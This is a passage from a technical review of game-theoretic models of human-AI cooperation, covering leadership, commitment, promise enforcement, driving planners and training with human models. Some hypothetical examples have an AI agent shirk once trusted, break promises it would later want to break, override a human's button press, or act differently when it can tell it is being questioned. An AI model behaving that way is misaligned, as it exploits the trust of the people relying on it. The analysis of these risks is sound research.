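If the AI agent leads, the human trusts it as long as q, the probability that it works carefully, is at least 2/3. The agent then gets 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q, which falls as q rises, so it commits to working carefully exactly two thirds of the time. It gets 3.33 and the human gets 2.67.

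Suppose the first stage of the two-stage procedure uses past records to model the AI agent as always working carefully. A rational human then always trusts the agent. Given that trust, the agent would get 3 for careful work and 4 for quick work, so the second stage chooses quick work and predicts a payoff of 4. The human gets 0 but could get 2 by checking, so the human's regret is 2. Once the human starts checking, the agent gets 0.

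| Order | Human trusts | AI agent is careful | Human's payoff | AI agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous play | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Human leads | 2/3 | always | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| AI agent leads | always | 2/3 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Two-stage procedure, as predicted | always | never | 0 | 4 |
| The same AI policy, after the human adapts | never | never | 2 | 0 |

Running the procedure again with the human fixed at checking would start a cycle. The AI agent would switch to careful work, the human would go back to trusting, and in the next run the AI agent would choose quick work again. If the pair spent equal time in each of the four cells, each player's payoff would average 2.25, less than in the Nash equilibrium.

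Each player would rather lead than follow in this game if a leader can commit to probabilities. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) studies the commitment value, which is what a player can secure by leading, as a possible solution concept. In this game, the commitment values are 3.67 for the human and 3.33 for the AI agent, and no outcome gives both players theirs.

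If a leader can commit only to a single action, the preferences change. A human leader would always check and the AI agent would always be careful, giving the human 3 and the AI agent 2. If the AI agent led, it would always be careful and the human would always trust it, giving the human 4 and the AI agent 3. Both players therefore prefer the AI agent to lead. In every version, the leader would gain by breaking the commitment or has to give up a gain to keep the follower's cooperation, so these payoffs depend on the follower seeing and believing the commitment.

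### When the follower is indifferent

If the human leads and trusts exactly two thirds of the time, careful and quick work give the AI agent the same payoff. The human's payoff then depends on which one the agent chooses, and is 3.67 for careful work and 0.67 for quick work.

In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and in a weak one, against the leader. Every finite matrix game has a strong equilibrium but may not have a weak one. For example, if the AI agent breaks ties against the human, trusting 66% of the time gives the human 3.66 and trusting 66.6% of the time gives 3.666. The human can always do slightly better by moving closer to 2/3, but at 2/3 the tie goes against the human and the payoff drops sharply, so no policy is best.

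*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the weak definition for a human leader. The weak and strong definitions are equivalent in this game because the AI agent has only one best response to each human action. In the experiments, how fast the AI agent adapted affected whether people ended up near the human-led equilibrium.

With real people, relying on a favourable tie is risky. At q = 2/3, the AI agent gets 1.33 instead of 3.33 if the human checks rather than trusts. Working carefully 70% of the time would lower the agent's payoff by only 0.03 if the human trusts, and would make trusting better for the human by 0.1.

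A margin that small is enough to make a perfect optimiser trust the AI agent, but not enough to make a Boltzmann human trust it reliably. With β = 1, a human facing q = 2/3 trusts only half the time, and the agent averages 2.33. If the agent always works carefully, the human trusts 73% of the time, and the average payoffs are 2.73 for the agent and 3.73 for the human. This is the agent's best commitment at β = 1. At β = 5, its best commitment is to work carefully about 87% of the time, and this figure falls towards two thirds as β grows further. In this game, an AI agent that leads therefore works carefully more often when the human responds less sharply to incentives.

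### When the two-stage procedure gives the same answer

If the human has one best policy regardless of what the AI agent does, the two-stage procedure gives the same result as a model in which the agent leads. For example, someone who has to leave at five will do so however the agent works. In such cases, stage one finds the right human policy whatever it assumes about the agent, so the agent gains nothing by anticipating the human's response.

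Computing the human's policy first may still give a different result from the model in which the human leads. Suppose checking quick work is so laborious that the human's payoff for it is −1 instead of 2. Trusting is then better for the human whether the AI agent works quickly or carefully, so a rational human in stage one always trusts. The AI agent works quickly, and the human gets 0. If the human could commit to checking one task in three, the AI agent would work carefully, because its payoffs haven't changed, and the human would still get 3.67.

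When interests are directly opposed, a cautious, rational human also chooses the same action as a human leader who can't randomise, because the response that is worst for the human is best for the AI agent. The delegation game happens to give this result too, although interests there are only partly opposed. A cautious human checks, because trusting gives 0 at worst and checking gives 2. The AI agent then works carefully, and the payoffs are 3 and 2.

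Computing the human's policy first is most useful when the human sees what the AI agent has done before choosing. Suppose that in the lifting game the agent moves first, in full view. The state now records where the agent is, so stage one computes a human response for each case. The human goes to the crate if the agent is there and carries boxes if it isn't. This response doesn't depend on any assumption about the agent, because the agent has no decision left to make. Stage two compares a payoff of 4 for going to the crate with 3 for not going, so the agent goes to the crate. A fixed human policy can therefore include reactions, and an AI agent that plans around it can lead through its visible actions. In longer encounters, though, the human's choice also depends on what the agent will do later, so stage one still needs an assumption about those later actions.

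When the human chooses imperfectly, the outcome can come close to that of human leadership by accident. Suppose the human in the delegation game expects careful work 80% of the time, so that trusting has an expected payoff of 3.2 and checking 2.8. With β = 1, the human trusts 60% of the time, which is below two thirds, so the AI agent works carefully. The human then gets 3.60 and the agent 2.60. With β = 3, the human is more rational and trusts 77% of the time, so the agent works quickly and the human gets only 0.46. The less rational human does better because they mistakenly check often enough to keep the agent careful.

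### Calculating a leader's policy

Maximising Uₕ(πₕ, BRᵣ(πₕ)) directly is awkward, because the AI agent's response can jump when πₕ changes slightly. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm described a way around this for two-player matrix games. It solves one linear programme for each of the follower's actions, where a linear programme maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. For a human leader and a chosen AI action a, the programme is

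maximise Σ πₕ(aₕ) Uₕ(aₕ, a)

subject to Σ πₕ(aₕ) Uᵣ(aₕ, a) ≥ Σ πₕ(aₕ) Uᵣ(aₕ, a′) for every other AI action a′,

where the sums run over the human's actions and the probabilities add up to 1. Each programme finds the leader's best policy among those that make a best response. The largest of the results is the leader's payoff in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the delegation game there are two programmes:

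- **Careful:** maximise 3 + p subject to 2 + p ≥ 4p. The answer is 3.67, at p = 2/3.
- **Quick:** maximise 2(1 − p) subject to 4p ≥ 2 + p. The answer is 0.67, also at p = 2/3.

The human therefore aims for careful work. With 100 actions on each side, the method requires solving 100 programmes with 100 unknowns each, which is easy for a computer.

A leader can also guarantee itself at least its Nash equilibrium payoff, provided the follower breaks ties in its favour. It can commit to its own part of the equilibrium, and the follower's part is then a best response. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves a more general result, comparing the full set of possible leader payoffs with the payoffs from Nash equilibria and from correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal such as a traffic light coordinates the players. The guarantee requires that the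 leader can randomise. In matching pennies, a leader who commits to one side of the coin always loses, while the Nash equilibrium gives each player an even chance of winning.

The two-stage procedure has no such guarantee, and in the delegation game it gives the AI agent a payoff of 0. The leader's guarantee holds only if the leader knows the follower's payoffs. If checking quick work were worth 2.5 to the human instead of 2, the human would trust only when q was at least 5/7. The human would then always check an AI agent that committed to q = 2/3, and the agent would get 1.33, half its Nash payoff.

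Uncertainty about the human's goals makes the calculation much harder. An AI agent that leads must consider how a person with each possible goal would respond to its policy. With 25 possible goals and five human actions, there are 5²⁵ combinations of responses, or about 3 × 10¹⁷, and the simplest extension of the method solves a linear programme for each combination. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment in such games is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. The two-stage procedure avoids this because its human policies don't depend on the AI agent's policy.

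With several human followers, each policy of the AI agent creates a game among the humans, which may have several equilibria. Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore define a Stackelberg equilibrium to include a rule for which equilibrium the followers will reach. Computing the leader's best strategy can be hard even in simple settings. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* considers players who each choose one resource, such as a road, whose cost depends on how many others use it. If followers break ties in the leader's favour, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation to the leader's best result in all such games, unless P = NP. The problem becomes easy if all players can use the same resources and costs always move in one direction as more players join.

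### Why Markov games are harder

Backward induction assumes that one can solve the last decision without looking at earlier ones, but a leader's commitment about the last decision may be valuable because it affects earlier ones. Suppose the human first chooses whether to keep a task or hand it to the AI agent, with no chance to check the agent's work. Keeping the task gives the human 2 and the agent 1. If the human hands it over, careful work gives the human 4 and the agent 3, while quick work gives the human 0 and the agent 4.

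Backward induction starts with the agent's choice. The agent does better with quick work, so the human expects 0 from handing over the task and keeps it, leaving the agent with 1. If the agent could commit to careful work, the human would hand over the task and the agent would get 3. If it could commit to probabilities, it would work carefully only half the time. The human would then expect 2 from either choice, and if they broke the tie by handing over the task, the agent would expect 3.5. To keep this best commitment, the agent must give up a gain when the human can no longer respond.

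A leader may also benefit from remembering what happened earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Gerstgrasser and Parkes point out that in a repeated version, a leader can give the follower a reason to cooperate by committing to tit-for-tat, which copies the follower's last action. Allowing policies to depend on the past greatly increases the number of possible policies.

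Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, study how much a leader gains from commitment and from correlated actions in Markov games. They compute the leader's policies by modifying QPACE, an algorithm for finding correlated equilibria.

A simpler approach lets the leader commit only to its current action at each step. This makes backward induction possible again, but it solves a different problem. In the example above, the AI agent would decide how to work only after receiving the task. It would choose quick work, so the human would keep the task.

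### Training the follower first

In games too large for exact calculation, reinforcement learning can search for the leader's policy. Nested training, the obvious method, is slow because the follower has to learn a new best response after each small change to the leader's policy.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes train the follower first, which resembles the two-stage procedure. In phase one, the follower meets a new random leader policy in every episode and learns to respond to all of them. In phase two, only the leader learns. But this follower's policy, π(a | s, ω), takes a description of the leader's policy as an input, where ω lists what the leader does in a fixed set of situations. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these are the start of the game, after the follower cooperates and after the follower defects. The human policy in the two-stage procedure has no input like ω, so the AI agent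 can change the state that the human sees but not what the human expects of its policy.

The leader also has to experience these questions during training. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that standard learning methods can fail if the follower best responds from the first step. In the task example, if the AI agent works quickly, the human keeps the task, so the agent gets no chance to learn that careful work would have brought it more tasks. If the human does hand over a task, perhaps while exploring, the agent gets a reward of 4 for quick work and 3 for careful work, which pushes it towards quick work and away from the best commitment.

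Their solution is to begin each training episode with the questions. The agent first says how it would do the task if given it. It gets no reward for answering, but the answer determines whether the human hands over the task. Episodes in which it answers "quickly" end with a payoff of 1, and those in which it answers "carefully" end with 3, so ordinary reinforcement learning can find the better policy. This works only if the agent acts in the game as it answered. In one of their experiments, adding a step counter to the leader's observations made learning fail, because the leader could then behave differently during the questions and the game.

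Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested the method on 12 repeated two-action games with ten rounds each. It came close to the theoretical optimum in all of them after about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. An earlier method that retrained the follower with Q-learning took at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still far from the optimum after 2 million. Another method had reached similar results after 1.28 billion steps, but its developers published no learning curves, so it may have reached them much sooner.

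They also applied their method to a two-player version of the video game *Space Invaders*. One player receives all the bullets and can sell them to the other, who earns 1 for each alien shot, ten times as much as the seller. Possible prices are 0.25 apart. When the seller led, it learned to charge a price just below the bullet's value to the buyer. When the buyer led, it learned to refuse any price much above the bullet's value to the seller. Whichever player the designers made the leader therefore got most of the gains from trade.

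The method suits games where the answers to a few questions describe the leader completely. The repeated games have five states and two actions, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 deterministic leader policies. With 1,000 states and five actions there would be 5¹⁰⁰⁰, and the follower would need a summary of the leader's policy. The trained follower is also an idealised substitute for a person, because people can't usually question an AI agent about every situation before they start working with it.

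### Cars that anticipate drivers' reactions

Driving is the best-known case in which researchers have made the AI agent the leader. Many autonomous cars, however, predict where other drivers will go and then plan a path around them. This resembles the two-stage procedure with a human model that leaves out the car. These cars tend to drive defensively, waiting for a gap in traffic because the model doesn't include drivers who make room.

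Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead had the car plan around the driver's reaction. They learned a reward function for human drivers from demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the observed behaviour. If x₀ is the current state and uᵣ and uₕ are the planned movements of the car and the driver over a short period, Sadigh and colleagues compute

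uᵣ* = the uᵣ that maximises Rᵣ(x₀, uᵣ, uₕ*(x₀, uᵣ)),

uₕ*(x₀, uᵣ) ≈ the uₕ that maximises Rₕ(x₀, uᵣ, uₕ).

The driver's plan uₕ* depends on the car's plan, so the car leads. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh later described the method as an approximate solution to a Stackelberg game.

The car had no hand-written rules for signalling, but it merged in front of a driver so that the driver slowed down, blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and reversed slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. When the car treated the driver as a moving obstacle, it merged behind. A user study by Sadigh and colleagues suggested that the car could influence real people as intended. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that planning around reactions was also more efficient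 than treating people as moving obstacles.

The effect of leadership shows up as an extra term in the slope that the car follows when it improves its plan:

dRᵣ/duᵣ = ∂Rᵣ/∂uᵣ + (∂Rᵣ/∂uₕ) · (∂uₕ*/∂uᵣ).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan while the driver's movements stay the same. The second is the effect through the driver's reaction. The two can have opposite signs, as in the delegation game with a Boltzmann human at β = 1 when the AI agent always works carefully. The direct effect of more careful work on the agent's payoff is −0.19 per unit of q, so an agent that took the human's behaviour as given would work less carefully. The effect through the human's trust is +0.59, so an agent that leads stays careful.

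In traffic, this second term can make a car too confident. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) object in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* that it treats the driver as a pure follower who knows the car's future path and fully accommodates it. They tested the term in a simulator where the car had to overtake a driver and merge in front. The simulated driver could predict the car's movements only half a second ahead. With the term, the car tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the two vehicles collided. Without it, the car overtook first and merged successfully.

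In another test, a car that planned two seconds ahead approached a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second. At every step the car predicted that the driver would accelerate as hard as possible for the next second. The driver never did, and the car had to brake abruptly to avoid a collision. These are single scenarios with a simulated driver, so they show how the method can fail but not how often it would fail with real people.

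Fisac and colleagues' own planner gives the car a weaker form of leadership. At each half-second step, the driver sees the car's current action and responds with a Boltzmann policy, but doesn't know the car's later actions. A program works backward from five seconds ahead and computes the values for both vehicles together, on a grid of up to 226,800 states. It can't compute the driver's policy first, because the driver's values at each step depend on what the car will do at the next step. A second planner then computes the car's detailed movements for the next half second.

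When this car came up behind a slower driver, it first moved close to encourage the driver to change lanes. If the driver stayed in the lane, the car changed lanes itself and overtook. Its assertiveness depended on the human model. It overtook with β = 1 but stayed behind with β below 0.3, because a less predictable driver was more likely to cause a collision.

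## Commitments by the AI agent

The human policies from stage one respond to the state but not to what the AI agent will later decide to do. The AI agent can still influence them in advance by making a commitment, which is a binding and observable restriction on its later actions. This works because the restriction becomes part of the state.

### Ruling out actions

In Heitzig and Potham's first equation, the human guards against the worst action in Aᵣ(s), the set of actions still open to the AI agent in state s. The state includes any promise the agent has made, such as a promise to go to the crate in a storeroom. This promise removes actions from Aᵣ(s), which can't make the worst remaining action any worse, so every human action looks at least as good as before, whatever the human's goal. If the agent only plans to go to the crate, the set and the human's policy stay the same.

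Stage one still computes the human's response to every commitment the agent might make, and stage two then chooses among those commitments. The modeller has to keep the list of commitments short because the number of possibilities grows quickly. With five actions in a state, the agent could leave open any of 31 sets of actions, and ten such states give 31¹⁰ combinations, or about 8 × 10¹⁴.

If the AI agent commits to Joint in the lifting game, Joint is worth 4 to the human and Solo is worth 2. A rational human now goes to the crate, and a Boltzmann human with β = 1 does so with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

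| AI agent | Payoff with a rational human | Human with β = 1 chooses Joint | Payoff with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, chooses Solo | 3 | 12% | 2.64 |
| No commitment, chooses Joint | 2 | 12% | 2.24 |
| Commits to Solo | 3 | 5% | 2.86 |
| Commits to Joint | 4 | 88% | 3.76 |

Going to the crate is the agent's worst choice unless it can promise to go, in which case it is the best. In the earlier variant where moving the crate together is worth 400, the promise would raise the payoff for a rational human from 3 to 400.

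A promise about probabilities wouldn't work. If the agent promises to go to the crate 90% of the time, it hasn't ruled out Solo, so a cautious human still expects 0 from Joint.

Human habits affect which commitment is best. Heitzig and Potham consider an AI-driven car that meets one human driver on a road. Suppose the driver keeps right out of habit 30% of the time. Otherwise, the driver has a 90% chance of picking the side the car has committed to, or tosses a coin if it has committed to neither. The two then choose the same side 93% of the time if the car commits to the right, but only 63% if it commits to the left. This is slightly worse than the 65% they reach if the car keeps right without committing.

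### Labelled and unlabelled buttons

In Heitzig and Potham's example with two buttons, the AI agent doesn't know whether the human wants task A or task B. It can do one of the tasks unasked, or let the human press a button first. It can also label the buttons, which commits it to doing A if the human presses one and B if the human presses the other.

The agent scores each option by X, the sum of squared success probabilities from equation (7) with ζ = 2.

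- **Labelled buttons:** if the human presses the right button with probability p, each goal succeeds with probability p, so X = 2p².
- **Acting unasked:** one goal succeeds for certain and the other never does, so X = 1.
- **Unlabelled buttons:** the human can only guess, so each goal succeeds half the time even if the agent has a private plan for each button, and X = 2 × (½)² = 0.5.

Labelling the buttons is best when 2p² > 1, or p is above about 0.71. For a Boltzmann human who has to press one of the two buttons, this requires β above about 0.88. The private plan is worse than ignoring the buttons, because the human's guess only adds uncertainty.

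The threshold is 2^(−1/ζ), where the choice of exponent ζ is a value judgement. It falls to 0.5 as ζ approaches 1 and rises to 0.79 at ζ = 3. With ζ = 2, someone who presses the right button 65% of the time scores 0.85 with labels, so the agent would take the choice away and choose the task itself, even though many people would rather keep an unreliable choice than lose it.

The agent can also commit to a procedure that catches mistakes. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, it promises to carry out an order after the human has confirmed it a set number of times. If the confirmations don't match the order, the process starts again. With a 10% chance of error at each press and a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted probability of getting the right task is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. The agent therefore asks for one confirmation, as Heitzig and Potham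 report in their 2026 version. The 2025 version gives two because its formula leaves out the delay in the first round.

### Is it best to commit to the best policy?

In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham also give a general result that the AI agent does best by committing immediately to the policy it would have followed without a commitment. It assumes a single human who is perfectly rational apart from fixed habits, and an agent that always takes its best action and can commit at the start to any pure policy, meaning one without randomness. It also assumes that the agent doesn't value commitments for their own sake and that they don't change the human's habits.

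The 2026 version replaces the worst-case assumption with a broader one, in which the human gives some probability to every action the agent hasn't ruled out. The human's goals must not depend on whether the agent commits. The human must also believe the agent's promise, because the proof requires the human to give no probability to the actions the agent has ruled out.

The proof holds the agent's behaviour fixed and changes only what the human knows. Let π* be the policy the agent would follow without a commitment. If the agent commits to π*, the human can still act as before and get the same results. The human also now knows what the agent will do and can choose the best response to it, so the human's chance of reaching each goal can't fall.

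This shows that a rational human does at least as well when the agent commits to π* as when it makes no commitment. It doesn't show that π* is the best policy to commit to, although both versions claim this. When the proof compares π* with another commitment, it uses the human's response to that commitment but still has the agent follow π*, so it leaves out how the agent's own behavior would change.

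The buttons are a counterexample. Without a commitment, the agent's best policy is to do A whatever the human presses, which gives X = 1. Committing to that policy still gives 1, while labelling the buttons gives a rational human 2. The same happens in the lifting game if the agent's objective is the shared payoff, because committing to Solo, its best action without a commitment, gives 3 and committing to Joint gives 4. The agent therefore has to compare commitments, which brings back the leader's problem of searching a very large number of policies.

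A promise of help can also reduce people's long-term power. It may persuade them to take a one-way path that they would otherwise have avoided. The promise lets people reach more goals, but those who take the path have fewer options afterwards. An agent that gives enough weight to the future could therefore prefer not to make the promise, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

Because humans make mistakes, a commitment can also lower the human's average payoff. Suppose that, given what the agent will do, one action is worth 10 to the human and another is worth 9. Without a commitment, a cautious human values them at 5 and 0, so with β = 1 the human chooses the better action 99% of the time and gets 9.99 on average. If the agent commits, the human learns that the two are nearly equal, chooses the better one only 73% of the time and gets 9.73 on average. The human's excessive caution had exaggerated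 the difference between the actions, which made mistakes less likely.

### Policies that are too complicated to explain

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI agent usually can't communicate every detail of a complicated policy. It has to choose a few promises instead, and a partial promise can do harm even if the human is rational. Suppose plan 1 guarantees the human 5 but would actually bring 10, because the agent would help without promising to. Plan 2 guarantees nothing. If the agent promises help with plan 2 only, which makes it worth 6, a cautious human switches to plan 2 and loses 4. Stage two would rule out this promise if its model of the human is right.

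For an agent with k buttons, Heitzig and Potham propose labelling each with a whole policy. They suggest finding the policies with a method like k-means clustering, which sorts items into groups:

1. Start with k randomly chosen goals, one per group.
2. Compute the agent's best policy for the goals in each group.
3. Move every goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.

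The human then needs to understand only what each button is for. People who choose imperfectly make more mistakes when there are more buttons, so adding buttons doesn't always help. If each button fulfils a different goal, the best number is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, this is about two buttons for a human with β = 1 and six for one with β = 2.

Even when the agent commits to a policy, the human sees only part of it. For example, a person may see that a robot is waiting at a crate without knowing how carefully it will lift. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) studies games in which the follower can observe some aspects of the leader's actions but not others.

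### Commitments that people can't see clearly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing the leader's action eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, explain and test the argument with this game, where the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
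| **Leader: S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader: C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's action, they match it, so the leader chooses S and gets 4.80. This changes if the follower instead receives a signal of the action that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is certain that the leader chose S will choose S whatever the signal, since a signal of C must be an error. But then the leader would get 6.40 by choosing C. The only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to choose C, which gives the leader 3.20, the same as with no chance to lead.

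Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this result depends on excluding mixed equilibria. In one such equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader chooses S 99% of the time. The follower chooses S after a signal of S, and about half the time after a signal of C. The leader's expected payoff is 4.78, almost the full advantage. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger show in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996) that in almost all games with several leaders and followers, at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives when the noise is small.

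Huck and Müller's experiment supports van Damme and Hurkens once players have some experience. With 1% noise, 19 of 20 leaders chose S by the fifth round. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 in the fifth, and in a separate ten-round session it rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Followers mostly trusted the signal, choosing C after a signal of S in only 16 of 212 cases. But followers had only two actions to tell apart, and they knew exactly how reliable the signal was.

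People may also not check what the agent has committed to. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, commitment loses its value if observing the leader slightly reduces the follower's payoff, just as it does when observation is noisy. A person who is sure what an AI agent has promised has no reason to spend ten minutes reading its terms, and if nobody reads them, the agent gains nothing by promising. Morgan and Vardy find that commitment regains its value if players choose imperfectly, as in quantal response equilibrium. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower gives up some payoff for a more precise signal.

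The two-stage procedure avoids Bagwell's argument if the human's beliefs about whether the agent will commit are fixed in advance. Suppose the human initially thinks the agent is as likely to commit to Joint as not, and then receives a message, of a kind that is right 90% of the time, that the agent has committed. The human is now 90% confident that it has. Heitzig and Potham's version for partly observed situations averages over this uncertainty, so Joint is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and Solo is worth 2. A rational human goes to the crate whenever their confidence is above 50%. If the starting belief came from the agent's computed policy instead, stage one would depend on stage two, and Bagwell's problem could return.

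If a cautious human thinks the agent might be able to break its promise, the forbidden action stays in Aᵣ(s), and the minimum gives it full weight even if the chance of that is only 1%. Such a human therefore benefits more from a credible way of enforcing a simple promise than from a detailed description of the agent's intentions.

### Promises that the agent would later want to break

Some commitments need no enforcement. Once the human is at the crate, the AI agent gets 4 from Joint and 0 from Solo, so it has no reason to break its promise to play Joint. A promise to work carefully in the delegation game does need enforcement, because the agent would gain by working quickly once the human trusts it.

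Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem can arise even when a government wants what is best for everyone. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. The government can announce that it won't build dams there, but if people build houses anyway, building the dams becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they build. Patents raise the same problem. A promise of protection encourages invention, but once the invention exists, society gains by letting everyone use it. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even if all households are identical.

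Kydland and Prescott's two-period argument shows where the loss comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ be people's decisions in the two periods, π₂ the government's later policy and S the social objective. A government that chooses π₂ when the time comes treats x₁ as settled. It therefore leaves out the term

(∂x₁/∂π₂) · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁),

which is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by what those decisions are worth. Choosing the best policy at each moment is optimal only if one of the two factors is zero.

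The two-stage procedure sets the first factor to zero by assumption, since the human policies don't respond to the agent's later policy unless the agent has made a commitment. If real people anticipate that policy, the agent's calculation has the fault that Kydland and Prescott describe. The second factor is zero if the only human is rational and shares the agent's objective, because that human has already chosen the best x₁. On a flood plain it isn't zero, because each builder ignores most of the cost of the dams.

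An agent that maximises human power doesn't fully share the human's objective, because it gains nothing from honouring a request the human has already made. If task B would leave the human with slightly more options, the agent would do B even after the human had pressed the button for A, unless the button's label was binding.

Commitment matters most when developers update the agent. If they recompute its best policy from the current state and leave out its past promises, the new policy will break any promise that is no longer useful. Kydland and Prescott considered policymakers who re-estimate how people behave after each policy change and then choose a new policy. In most of their model economies, this process settled on a policy that was worse than a rule fixed in advance, and in some plausible ones it never settled.

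Developers can avoid this by treating the agent's commitments as part of the state and letting updates choose only among the actions still in Aᵣ(s). If people can't verify that updates respect this limit, they will become less confident in the commitments. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of cancelling the agent's promise to go to the crate without the human noticing. After 69 updates, the promise is less than 50% likely to still hold, and a rational human goes back to carrying boxes.

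A binding promise can also lead to a worse outcome when circumstances change. Suppose an injury will force the human to carry boxes with probability r. An unconditional commitment to Joint then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − r) + 2r = 4 − 2r, which is better than the 3 from no commitment only if r is below one half. A commitment to go to the crate unless the human reports an injury gives 4 − r, which is better than 3 for any r below 1. But each exception makes the promise longer and harder to check, and a cautious human will assume that the agent uses any exception whose conditions the human can't observe.

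## Using human models learned from data or simulated users

Heitzig and Potham derive the human policies from assumptions about goals, habits and caution. In most applied work, researchers instead fit a model to records of what people did, freeze it and train the AI agent to play with it.

### Imitate, freeze, train

The usual steps are:

1. Record people doing the task, often with one another.
2. Fit a policy to the records. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, chooses the policy π̂ₕ that maximises Σ log π̂ₕ(aₜ | sₜ) over all recorded steps, so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible.
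3. Freeze π̂ₕ and train the AI agent against it by reinforcement learning, as in stage two.
4. Test the agent with a second human model, fitted to different records, and then with people.

A human model's behaviour towards the AI agent depends on the records it learns from. People who work with one another expect a human partner, so a model that imitates them behaves as if its partner were human. Suppose that pairs of people in the storeroom nearly always lift the crate together. The model goes to the crate, and an AI agent trained with it learns to go there too. If people trusted a machine less and came only 15% of the time, the agent would earn more by carrying boxes (2.55) than by waiting at the crate (2.3).

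*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested the method in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate the soup and deliver it for 20 points. In one of the five kitchens the cooks easily collide, and in another they work in separate rooms and have to pass everything over a counter.

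The dataset contains 12 to 17 games between people for each kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. It excludes games that scored less than roughly what one cook could score alone, so the human model doesn't reflect the weakest pairs. Half the games were used to train the human model, and the other half to train a second model, the proxy, which stood in for people during tests.

Because there were so few games, the imitation network received 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion, instead of the full state. The fitted models sometimes walked into an obstacle forever, so a rule made them act at random after three steps in the same position. When the AI agent trained with a competent human model from the start, it often left all the cooking to the model. In four of the five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, in which an agent practises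 with copies of itself, and then phased in the human model.

In simulation, agents trained only by self-play scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the proxy. The agent trained against the human model did much better with the proxy. An agent trained with the proxy itself did better still, and the difference between these last two agents' scores measures how much errors in the human model hurt performance.

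The user study had 60 participants, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained against the human model scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but only after Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in which the person did nothing, the record was too short or the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games put back, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The effect was also weaker than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the frozen proxy couldn't do.

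### Varied partners in place of human data

The imitation is more erratic than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it encounters more situations. This variety alone might explain the improvement, even if the imitation doesn't resemble a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee et al., 2021) turned the idea into a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The first stage uses self-play to train 32 agents that differ only in their random seed, and saves a copy of each when it is untrained, when it reaches half its final score and when it is fully trained. The second stage freezes these 96 policies and trains the AI agent to do well with a partner drawn at random from them. Agents with different seeds learn different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around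 a counter, and the earlier copies add partners with lower levels of skill.

The early versions were essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with each of three kinds of test partner.

| Test partner | Trained with all versions | Trained with final versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

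Adding different network designs to the population didn't help further. Increasing the number of training partners from 4 to 32 raised deliveries with the imitation from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

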